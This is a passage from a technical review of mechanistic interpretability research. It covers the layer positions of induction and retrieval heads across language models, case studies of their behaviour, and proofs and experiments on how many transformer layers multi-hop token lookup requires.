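Some of the variation between models may have nothing to do with size or design. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured the share of attention that each head gives to the previous token in ordinary stories. The study covered four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per model, each from a different random seed.

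The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in every run, but not always in the same layer. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The four sizes showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and late layers gave less attention to the previous token on average.

Trott's study concerns previous-token heads, so it bears on induction heads only indirectly. A previous-token head can move by a layer without its induction head moving, as long as it stays in an earlier layer than the induction head. The position results are also less robust than the timing results. They changed when Trott instead compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, while the timing results stayed the same.

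Trott also writes that induction heads tend to occupy similar relative positions across models, citing Olsson and colleagues. But their appendix supports this at best for their largest models, since the induction heads in their small attention-only models are in the last layer.

Xu found that the seed had a much larger effect in six runs of an 8-layer model with 51 million parameters. The training data mixed simple children's stories with a retrieval task, in which the model had to repeat a secret code stated earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered it only to 83%. In the other five runs, the heads that stood out were in layers 6 to 8.

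An induction head that uses K-composition can't be in the first layer, so the change from layer 8 to layer 1 doesn't show such a head moving between layers. The retrieval task doesn't require an induction head, because its codes come from a fixed list of 512 words and a first-layer head could learn to attend to any word on the list, regardless of what came before it. The seed may therefore have determined which mechanism the model learned, which would explain the change in depth.

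In one of the five runs with late heads, accuracy fell from 53% to 27% when Xu removed the late heads, and to 25% when Xu removed the four first-layer heads identified in the other run. So two runs can share part of a circuit even when a search for the most prominent heads finds them in completely different layers.

### Attention design

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024 to save memory. At each position, a layer compresses the residual-stream vector into a shorter one, and all the layer's heads compute their values and most of each key from this shorter vector. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026, *Through the Bottleneck*) trained a 24-layer model of this type with 114 million parameters. They found that five of its 192 heads were induction heads, all in layer 13, at a relative depth of 0.54.

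They suggest that the compressed vector makes it efficient for induction heads to share a layer. If the five heads were distributed across layers independently, the probability of all five being in the same one would be about three in a million. But independence isn't a realistic assumption, because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream under any attention design.

The study includes no model with standard attention trained in the same way, so it cannot show that latent attention causes the clustering. It contrasts its result with the spread of induction heads across layers that it credits Olsson and colleagues with finding. But in the small attention-only models of that earlier study, which use standard attention, the induction heads also share a single layer.

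Another weakness is that the researchers scored heads on 50 short passages of children's stories instead of repeated random tokens. In ordinary stories, a head can attend to the token after an earlier match for reasons other than induction, and the five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25. The three strongest previous-token heads are, however, in earlier layers than these five (layers 3, 4 and 11), as the two-head circuit requires. S and colleagues present the work as an initial data point, not a settled account of latent attention.

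Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, might have a similar effect. Heads that share keys can more easily end up attending to the same tokens, which would produce clusters within a layer. In Venkatesh's heatmaps, high scores in the Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, cluster in bands of middle-to-late layers. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, which use standard attention, high scores are scattered across the network with no dominant layer.

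But the cluster in Qwen2.5-1.5B still extends over seven layers, so sharing keys doesn't confine induction to one layer. Pythia-160M, which doesn't share keys, also has one clearly dominant layer. Within Pythia, induction heads are more scattered in larger models, which is a reason to compare attention designs only between models of similar size.

### Growing and looping layers

How a model acquires its depth can also determine where its induction heads are. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models that each apply 36 layers to every token and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. This rules out differences in data as an explanation, which most of the comparisons between model families can't do as easily.

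One of the three is a standard model. Another is depth-grown. It starts with four layers, and at intervals during training the researchers add a copy of a four-layer block from the middle of the network. The copied layers start with the same weights as the originals and then train independently. After eight such steps, the model has 36 layers.

Most strong induction heads in the finished model descend from heads that already behaved like induction heads in the early stages, when the network was shallow. Copying therefore spreads induction heads through the network in a repeating pattern. If the original model has an induction head in layer 2 and each copied block goes directly after the block it came from, the head has counterparts in layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to layer 34, at relative depths from 0.06 to 0.94. Later training can change the copies, so some may no longer be induction heads.

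The depth of an induction head in a depth-grown model reflects how the researchers built the network as well as what the computation needs. A standard 36-layer model could do the same task with its induction heads in quite different layers. Depth-grown models are therefore a counterexample to any general rule about where induction heads lie, even one limited to models with the same size and training data.

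In the looped model, a single head can act at two depths. The model applies 10 layers once, then a block of 8 layers twice, then another 10 layers once, so it has 28 distinct layers but runs 36 steps. A head in the second layer of the block acts at steps 12 and 20, with the same weights but different input. Counted in steps, its relative depth would be both 0.33 and 0.56. The study found repeated patterns of induction across the two passes, similar to those in the grown model.

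## Case studies of induction and retrieval heads in larger models

To find out what induction heads do on text other than random tokens, Olsson and colleagues picked three heads that pass the random-token test in their 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model and examined what else each one does:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
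| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head behaves much like the heads in two-layer models. In the opening of Harry Potter, it predicts repeated names and phrases such as "a small son". When the first few sentences are repeated, it predicts them in full.

The translation head works on text that appears in English, French and German. If "the cat sat" came earlier and the text has now reached "le chat", the head would attend to "sat", the word whose translation comes next. Its attention jumps around a little because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. The head generally helps with the correct translation, but it sometimes attends to the right word without raising the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Its low copying score fits this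 guess, since a head that passes on a word's meaning for later layers to translate needn't raise the logit of the token it attends to.

The test for the pattern-matching head uses generated lines that each follow one of four templates, such as a month and an animal or a colour and an animal. Each line ends with a colon and the number of its template. At the colon after "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line with "April fish", which follows the same template, even though "grey bird" shares a word with the current line. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons goes to the correct positions, compared with about a quarter if it were spread evenly over the earlier labels.

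The paper places this head in layer 8 in its table but in layer 26 in its text, so the example can't show whether abstract matching happens early or late in the network.

Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the same head might do both literal and fuzzy induction. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general procedure, just as copying an English sentence is a translation from English into English. Alternatively, a head could match literally when it reads token embeddings directly and more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed, such as a representation that "cat" and "chat" share. They tested neither explanation. They chose the three heads by hand and did not test the effect of removing them. They claim only that the examples make it plausible that induction heads play a large role.

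### Matching by sound, copying as usual

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting attention heads and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. They find induction heads in all layers. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers tend towards fuzzy induction. Some match words across languages, and others match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

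Surveys of individual heads found a narrower range than "all layers", and Luger and colleagues' measure may explain part of the difference. They compute their induction score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens, so a head can score fairly well without doing induction. That may be why the range includes the first layer, where an induction head of the usual kind can't exist. The score also counts only literal matches, so it misses fuzzy heads that rarely match identical tokens.

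Their most detailed example is a head that responds to rhyme. In one poem, a line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam". At the second token of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't occurred before, so this can't be literal induction.

To find out why the head attends there, Luger and colleagues describe the residual stream in terms of features, directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. They use a dictionary of 10 million features from a separately trained network. If $d_f$ is the direction of feature *f* and $a_f(i)$ is how active it is at position *i*, the vector at that position is approximately $\sum_f a_f(i)\,d_f$. Substituting this into the formula for the attention score gives one term for every pair of features:

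$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_f \sum_g a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g$$

The largest terms show which properties at the two positions made the score high. In a literal induction head, the top pair would be "the current token is X" at the current position and "this token comes after X" at the earlier one. For "gleam", the top pair is an *ea* sound at the end of a line and a line break after an *ee* sound.

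The same decomposition of the OV circuit shows what the head copies. The top pair is "the current token is a line break" and "output a line break", as in literal induction. The head therefore matches by sound but copies the literal token, so its output favours a line break after "gleam".

A line break has no sound, so an earlier layer must have recorded the sound of the preceding word there. A previous-token head does a similar job, but the property recorded here is more abstract. Luger and colleagues traced such a link for a different head, one that responds to places that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, that head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". This is K-composition in a commercial model, though not in an induction head.

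The decomposition covers one pair of positions at a time, so it leaves out the scores of all the competing positions, which also affect attention. Luger and colleagues did not ablate the rhyme head, so it is unknown how much the model relies on it.

A single head may not be the right unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer model whose clearest induction heads were in layers 4 and 10. They trained one feature dictionary on the value vectors from both layers together and compared it with separate dictionaries for each layer. The joint dictionary needed roughly half as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that the two layers carry overlapping information. If induction is shared in this way, it cannot be fully located in one layer. However, the dictionaries covered all the heads in those layers, not just induction heads,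 and the team describes its results as preliminary.

### Why a narrow task can mislead

Earlier work at Anthropic identified a head in Haiku 3.5 that picks out the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues looked at the ordinary text on which this head was most active and found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples. The head also attends to relevant content when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue between two speakers.

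In each case, the head's OV circuit copies what is stored at the attended position, much as an induction head's does. Its QK circuit matches positions where the model is about to produce some content with positions where that content is marked as relevant. The features differ completely between tasks, but the head's key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, of which answering multiple-choice questions is a small part. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on new text.

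Another head, known for helping to measure the width of a line of text, also has unrelated functions. It connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on ordinary text.

The random-token test is also narrow, so a head in a small model and a head in a large one may have equal scores but mostly perform different functions. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) estimates that classic one-token induction accounts for less than 2% of attention on prose. The heads may still be important, because a small share of attention can have a large effect on particular tokens.

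### Copying words instead of tokens

Literal induction copies one token at a time, which works poorly for translation because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* proposes that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name at once. The researchers looked for them in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

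Their test relies on words with several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. They write a sequence of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add only "w".
2. They make a corrupted version in which the first half consists of other tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears.
3. They run the corrupted version but replace one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", with its output from the original version.
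4. They record how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

A literal induction head at that position would copy the next token, "w", which wouldn't help predict "ax" because the prompt already contains the "w". A head that makes "ax" more likely must have passed on something about the rest of the word. To check that such heads don't simply copy several tokens ahead, the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of a word. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third as big as with real words.

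They also ranked the heads by how much each one raised the probability of the next random token, which measures literal copying. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped little and attended to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token, "window", while concept heads attend to its last token, "ane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. A few heads do both to some extent.

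Ablation further distinguished concept heads from token heads. The models were given a list of ten words and had to complete a second list with the same words, their translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying random tokens, and removing token heads did the reverse. The model could still copy English words after either ablation because either kind of head can do it. The other models gave similar results, except that the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

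With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into a one-line expression with the same meaning.

The concept heads' output also seems largely independent of language. The researchers took the output of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish into Italian and inserted it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7B then tended to give the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Inserting the output of function-vector heads instead, which represent the task, changed the output language but kept the word.

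In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function-vector head, so the two roles aren't fully separate. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating function-vector heads did the most damage to few-shot learning. Because of this overlap, some of that damage could come from losing fuzzy induction rather than the task representation.

Concept heads can fail the random-token test, so a survey of literal induction heads could miss many of them. One head can also do both kinds of induction, as the translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model does. The separation between literal and concept heads was weaker for single-token words, where literal heads may help with translation too. Some literal heads may develop into concept heads during training. Some of OLMo-2-7B's top concept heads were good at literal copying earlier in training, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

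The results on depth seem to conflict with those from Haiku 3.5, where literal heads are early and fuzzy ones come later. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, concept heads are concentrated in the early-middle layers, and token heads are scattered but more often late. The different ranking methods may explain the conflict. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* ranks heads by their effect on the output, which could favour late literal heads because few layers can alter what they write. A concept head has to come early enough for later layers to turn the concept into tokens. *HeadVis* ranks heads by attention alone, so neither effect applies. The order of literal and fuzzy induction is therefore still unclear.

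### Retrieval heads

Language models can also find a fact in a long document and repeat it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, attribute this largely to a small set of heads they call retrieval heads. They look for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and then ask the model about it. One hidden sentence is advice for visitors to San Francisco to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" on a sunny day.

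As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if it attends most strongly to that same token inside the hidden sentence. Its retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies in this way:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head *h* copies. A head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

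"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Yi with 6 and 34 billion, Qwen1.5 with 14 billion, Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each, about 3–6% of heads passed the threshold for counting as retrieval heads, and 45–73% scored zero.

Removing about 50 of the top retrieval heads, or roughly 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the test below 50 out of 100. Removing random heads did much less damage. With a few retrieval heads missing, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With more missing, it gave a fluent but wrong answer, such as going to the beach. Removing retrieval heads from Mistral 7B also made it worse at answering questions about news articles and at step-by-step reasoning, which has to refer back to the question, but made little difference when the model answered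 directly from what it had learned in training.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found a similar pattern in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where 4.1–8.5% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. Removing all 87 retrieval heads from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram's test for retrieval heads was looser than Wu and colleagues' because a head only had to attend to the hidden sentence, not to the exact token the model was producing.

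Heads that behave as retrieval heads appear, and are causally important, in models from several families with between 6 and 34 billion parameters. It is less certain that they make up a constant share of all heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size that had either many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. Both kinds had a similar number of retrieval heads, so retrieval heads made up a larger share in the models with wide heads.

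There is also little evidence that these heads appear in the same layers across separately trained models. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores correlated at above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, which shows that further training leaves the heads in place but not where separately trained models develop them. Between families, the correlation was below 0.1, but this doesn't show that the layers differ. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models could have the same number of retrieval heads in every layer without any head-by-head correlation.

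Results depend on the detector even within one model. When Bayram used a stricter copying score instead, the two sets of heads in Qwen2.5-7B shared only 22% of their combined members. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how well they distinguish relevant documents. Its top eight heads lay in lower layers than the top eight on the needle test, and the two groups had no heads in common. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a strict copying score can miss heads that find information by meaning, for instance when the answer paraphrases the text.

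### Different heads at different moments

Wu and colleagues found that some retrieval heads were active in every context they tried, including 12 in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, while weaker ones copied only certain phrases. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues tracked retrieval heads token by token in five models with about 3 to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied from the hidden sentence at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once.

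Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of this activity. They measure overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the active heads and a fixed list was 0.35 for the top 20 heads and 0.12 for the top 100. But the similarity between 13 active heads and a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads were in the top 100. The active set changes from token to token, but mostly within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

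They also removed whichever heads were active at each step, which did far more damage than removing the same number from the fixed list. This is partly because they selected exactly the heads attending to the right token at that moment. Still, it shows that removing a short fixed list of heads can underestimate how much a model depends on retrieval.

The set of active heads also changed during HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts from the text. A head's score was its share of attention on all the supporting facts together, so the result can't show whether one head finds the first fact and another uses it to find the second, as multi-step retrieval would require.

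### How far retrieval and induction heads overlap

In principle, a literal induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token, while a retrieval head has to find the passage that answers a question, and that passage may share few words with the question. Wu and colleagues consider the two kinds of head similar because both search for information and repeat it, but different because induction heads infer a rule. Bayram likewise writes that the two need not coincide.

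However, the retrieval score can't cleanly separate literal induction from search by meaning. Suppose the model has started its answer with "eat a sandwich in Dolores". A literal induction head now attends to the token after the earlier "Dolores", which is "Park". This counts as retrieval because "Park" is in the hidden sentence and is the token the model is about to produce. Only the start of the answer requires a search by meaning. On a ten-token sentence, a head that did only literal induction could in principle score 0.9, although common words such as "a" would often make it attend to the wrong token.

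*RazorAttention* (2024) uses this overlap to reduce the memory needed for long texts, keeping distant tokens available only to the heads that rely on them. It selects these heads by testing the model on repeated random tokens, taking the top 14% by attention to the token after the earlier occurrence and the top 1% by attention to the earlier occurrence. Both groups were crucial for retrieval. This suggests that many retrieval heads score well on an induction test, but 14% is several times the share of heads that Wu and colleagues identified as retrieval heads, so the selection could include most retrieval heads along with many others.

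Some heads seem to combine the two kinds of search. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* describes 13 "reader heads" that attend more strongly to an earlier passage when its last two tokens match the current text than when only one does. In some heads, the difference is about tenfold. When several earlier passages match only the last token, the heads still favour one over another, apparently because of its content. The study did not include ablations of these heads, so it doesn't show what they contribute to the model's output.

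A more direct test would score every head on both induction and retrieval, then remove only those that score highly on one but not the other, as Yin and Steinhardt did with induction and function-vector heads. If long-context retrieval survived the removal of heads that do only literal induction, the two would be separate mechanisms that look alike once the model has started its answer.

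## Proofs about how many layers repeated lookup needs

The two-layer circuit shows that two layers are enough for induction, but not that one layer is too few, because a one-layer model might use a method nobody has found. A proof can rule out such a method for every possible setting of the weights. Similar proofs set limits on multi-step retrieval.

### Why a small single layer fails

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do induction only if it is very large. In this version of the task, the model must output at every position the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there is none. It must be correct on every possible input.

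The theorem allows any functions to compute the queries, keys and values, and these functions can differ from position to position. Any function can also turn the layer's output into an answer, so the theorem covers models with an MLP after the attention. The only restriction is on size, measured as the product *hmp* of the number of heads *h*, the embedding dimension *m* and the number of bits *p* that store each number. With one layer, this product must grow at least in proportion to the input length *n*, while with two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough and *p* only has to grow with the logarithm of *n*. Sanford and colleagues therefore call the gap exponential.

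The proof uses a standard puzzle about communication. Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and she can send Bob only one message. If her message had fewer than *k* bits, two different strings would have to share the same message, and Bob would get one of them wrong at a place where they differ. A small one-layer model that did induction would let Alice send less than this:

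1. Alice and Bob write a sequence together. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1101 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is 0 1 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?.
2. At the final question mark, induction gives the token after the earlier question mark. This is 0, the bit Bob wants.
3. In a single layer, the key and value at each position depend only on the token there and on the position itself. Each head's output is a weighted average of values, so it splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice can compute her part without knowing Bob's tokens.
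4. For each head, Alice sends the average over her tokens and their total weight. Bob adds his own part and finishes the computation.

Alice's message has at most *C·hmp* bits, where *C* is a constant. It needs at least *k* bits, and the sequence has *n* = 2*k* + 1 tokens, so

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

With two layers, the argument fails at step 3. A previous-token head in the first layer can copy Bob's question mark into the position of the bit that follows it, so Alice can no longer compute the second layer's keys on her own. The smeared keys in Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models violate the same assumption, because each key depends on two tokens.

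The theorem barely constrains models of ordinary size. A layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, as in GPT-2 small, and 16-bit numbers has an *hmp* of about 12,000. With the constants in the proof, the bound rules out such a layer only for inputs of very roughly 100,000 tokens or more, and GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024. On shorter inputs, a one-layer model may fail because training doesn't find a solution that exists. Sanford and colleagues note that *Birth of a Transformer* reported difficulty training one-layer models on an induction task.

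### The k-hop task

Six months earlier, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had introduced a version of the task with several lookups. One hop goes from a token to the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. The *k*-hop task applies this rule *k* times, each time starting from where the last hop ended. If $X_i$ is the token at position *i*, the hops lead to the positions

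$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1\bigl(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)\bigr)$$

and the answer is the token at position $\text{find}^k(i)$. If a hop finds no earlier occurrence, there is no answer.

Their example is the sequence *baebcabebdea*. The final *a* is at position 12. The previous *a* is at position 6, and the token after it is the *b* at position 7, so one hop gives *b*. The most recent *b* before position 7 is at position 4, and the token after it is the *c* at position 5, so two hops give *c*. There is no earlier *c*, so a third hop finds no token.

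The table shows where one, two and four hops lead from every position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| One hop | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |
| Two hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
| Four hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |

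### How each layer can double the reach

A transformer works on all positions at once, so it can follow many short chains in parallel and then join them. This can take fewer layers than the obvious method, which does one hop per layer after the first and so needs *k* + 1 layers for *k* hops.

The first two layers find where one hop leads, as in ordinary induction. Each position now holds the number of the position its hop leads to, as shown in the "One hop" row of the table.

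In the third layer, position 12 has the number 7 stored, so it attends to position 7. It copies the number 5, which position 7 stored after its own hop, and so now holds the position two hops away. Every other position does the same, which gives the "Two hops" row. In the fourth layer, position 11 attends to position 8, two hops away, and copies the result of position 8's two hops, which is position 2. Position 11 has now covered four hops. Each further layer doubles the number of hops by joining two chains of equal length, so a model with *L* layers can cover $2^{L-2}$ hops.

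From the third layer on, heads use Q-composition, because their queries come from a stored position, and V-composition, because they copy what an earlier head wrote.

Sanford and colleagues state that a transformer with one head per layer can do *k* hops with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For *k* = 16 this gives 6 layers, compared with 17 for one hop at a time. The published proof doesn't quite support the formula when *k* lies between two powers of two. For *k* = 3 the formula gives three layers, but the steps in the proof then cover only two hops. One more layer fixes this, so the doubling argument itself supports rounding up instead of down. The depth still grows only with the logarithm of *k*.

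Recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time, can't use this shortcut. Sanford and colleagues prove that these networks need either at least *k* layers or a width that, for a given *k*, grows in proportion to the length of the input.

### The conjecture behind the lower bound

Doubling shows that logarithmic depth is enough. To argue that a much shallower model would fail, Sanford and colleagues rely on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, an unproven claim about parallel computing. It concerns a network of machines that each have far too little memory to hold the whole input. In every round, each machine computes on its stored data and then exchanges messages with the others. The conjecture states that to distinguish one ring of *N* points from two rings of *N*/2 points, these machines need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as log *N*.

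Such machines can simulate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds. Sanford and colleagues also show how to write the rings as a sequence of tokens in which two hops follow one link. After *k* hops, the chain has followed *k*/2 links, so it is back where it started if there are two rings of *k*/2 points, but only halfway round if there is one ring of *k* points. A transformer whose depth grew more slowly than log *k* would therefore let the machines distinguish the two cases faster than the conjecture allows.

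Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, describe the conjecture as widely believed but mention a known barrier to proving bounds of this kind. They show that logarithmic depth is still enough with a form of attention that takes less computation, in which each query attends only to keys close to it.

The lower bound describes how depth grows, so it doesn't show that the formula gives the exact minimum. It also applies only if the embedding dimension times the number of heads per layer is somewhat smaller than *k*. In GPT-2 small, this product is 768 × 12 = 9,216. Taken literally, the bound would start to matter only for chains of more than about 9,000 hops, so it sets no useful limit for questions that need two or three lookups.

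### More heads in a single layer

Extra heads can make up for missing layers only to a limited extent. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention-only layer with *k* heads can't do *k* + 1 hops, no matter how many dimensions it has or how precise its numbers are.

The smallest case, two hops with one head, shows how the proof works. Take two bits, *x* and *y*, and encode them as follows:

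| *x* | *y* | Sequence | After one hop | After two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b | 0 |

The correct answer is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the logit of 0 minus the logit of 1, multiplied by the denominator of the softmax. The denominator is positive, so *F* is positive when the model prefers 0 and negative when it prefers 1. No token in the sequence depends on both bits, so *F* is a sum of terms that involve *x* alone, *y* alone or neither. For any such sum,

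$$F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0)$$

But if a model is always right, the left side is at least zero and the right side is negative, which is impossible.

With *k* heads, multiplying out the denominators gives products of *k* terms, each involving at most *k* bits. Rajaraman and colleagues encode *k* + 1 bits so that following *k* + 1 hops shows whether an odd number of them are 1. Every product then leaves out at least one bit, and a similar cancellation gives a contradiction.

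Unlike the bound on *hmp*, this result applies to very short inputs. For example, no layer with two heads can do three hops correctly on every sequence of 11 tokens. But the result doesn't cover layers with an MLP. It may also greatly understate how many heads are needed, because the known one-layer solutions use a number of heads that grows exponentially with the number of hops. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether fewer heads would be enough.

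### What trained models learn

A solution can exist without training ever finding it. Sanford and colleagues therefore trained small models of the GPT-2 type on the *k*-hop task. Each input started with a number *k* from 0 to 16, followed by 99 random letters from an alphabet of four, with no letter twice in a row. The model had to give the *k*-hop answer at every position. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 32 new sequences in each. The main series had four heads per layer and an embedding dimension of 128:

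| Layers | Parameters | Hops that doubling can cover | Hops the trained model did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 million | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.61 million | 2 | up to 2 |
| 4 | 0.81 million | 4 | up to 4 |
| 5 | 1.01 million | 8 | up to 8 |
| 6 | 1.21 million | 16 | up to 16, the most tested |

The three-layer model made errors on at most 1% of tokens for one and two hops, but its error rate rose quickly from three hops on. Sanford and colleagues think the results match their formula. The results fit better if the logarithm is rounded up, since rounding down would mean three layers are enough for three hops and four layers for seven.

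Depth was not an absolute limit, however. The four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong on 16 hops, which is still better than guessing. Sanford and colleagues point out that the embedding dimension of 128 was larger than the 100-token context. A model could therefore collect much of the input at one position and do some of the computation in its MLPs. Doubling both the number of heads and the embedding dimension helped about as much as adding a layer but required far more parameters. The wider five-layer model has 4.0 million, over three times as many as the narrower six-layer model.

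The researchers also compared the models' attention with the construction in the proof. For one input with *k* = 16, they plotted heads from each layer of the six-layer model:

| Layer | Construction attends to | Trained model attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous token | previous token |
| 2 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 3 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 4 | 2 hops away | 2 hops away |
| 5 | 4 hops away | 3 hops away |
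| 6 | 8 hops away | 8 hops away |

Averages over ten inputs showed the same general progression, with heads in later layers attending to positions more hops away. In the four-layer model, which can do four hops, the pattern also matched the construction. When the same model had to do 16 hops, one head in its second layer still attended to the position one hop away, but heads in deeper layers had no clear pattern.

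This is good evidence that training can produce something close to the doubling method, although it comes only from attention patterns, not ablations. Doubling also depends on copying positions, which is easier in GPT-2-style models than in models with rotary attention.

### Models with layers to spare

Large models have far more layers than the doubling method needs for a few lookups. With 40 layers, the method could in principle cover $2^{38}$, or about 275 billion, hops. If a model that deep fails at a question that needs two lookups, it is unlikely to be because it has too few layers for the chain itself.

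A model can also use fewer layers if it outputs intermediate results. Each new token passes through all the layers, so the model can do one hop, output the result and continue from there. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer of limited size needs at least *k* intermediate tokens for *k* hops.

For a model that answers directly, the proofs show how many layers are enough, but not which layers training will use. Four layers are enough for four hops whether the model has 12 layers or 40. The model could use the first four layers, four near the middle, or layers spread over the whole network, so the proofs are compatible with all three hypotheses about depth.

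In one experiment, changing the amount of training data changed both the method and the layers a model used for lookup, although the architecture and the task stayed the same. Sanford and colleagues trained the six-layer model again on only 1,000 sequences, which it saw repeatedly. On the three-hop task, this model attended one hop away in layers 4, 5 and 6. It did not use doubling, and apparently followed the chain one hop at a time at the end of the network. The model trained on unlimited data already did its first hop in layer 2.

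Even within one model, a head can do different steps for different tasks. In the six-layer model trained on unlimited data, one head in the last layer attended one, three, five or seven hops away, depending on the number of hops specified in the input.

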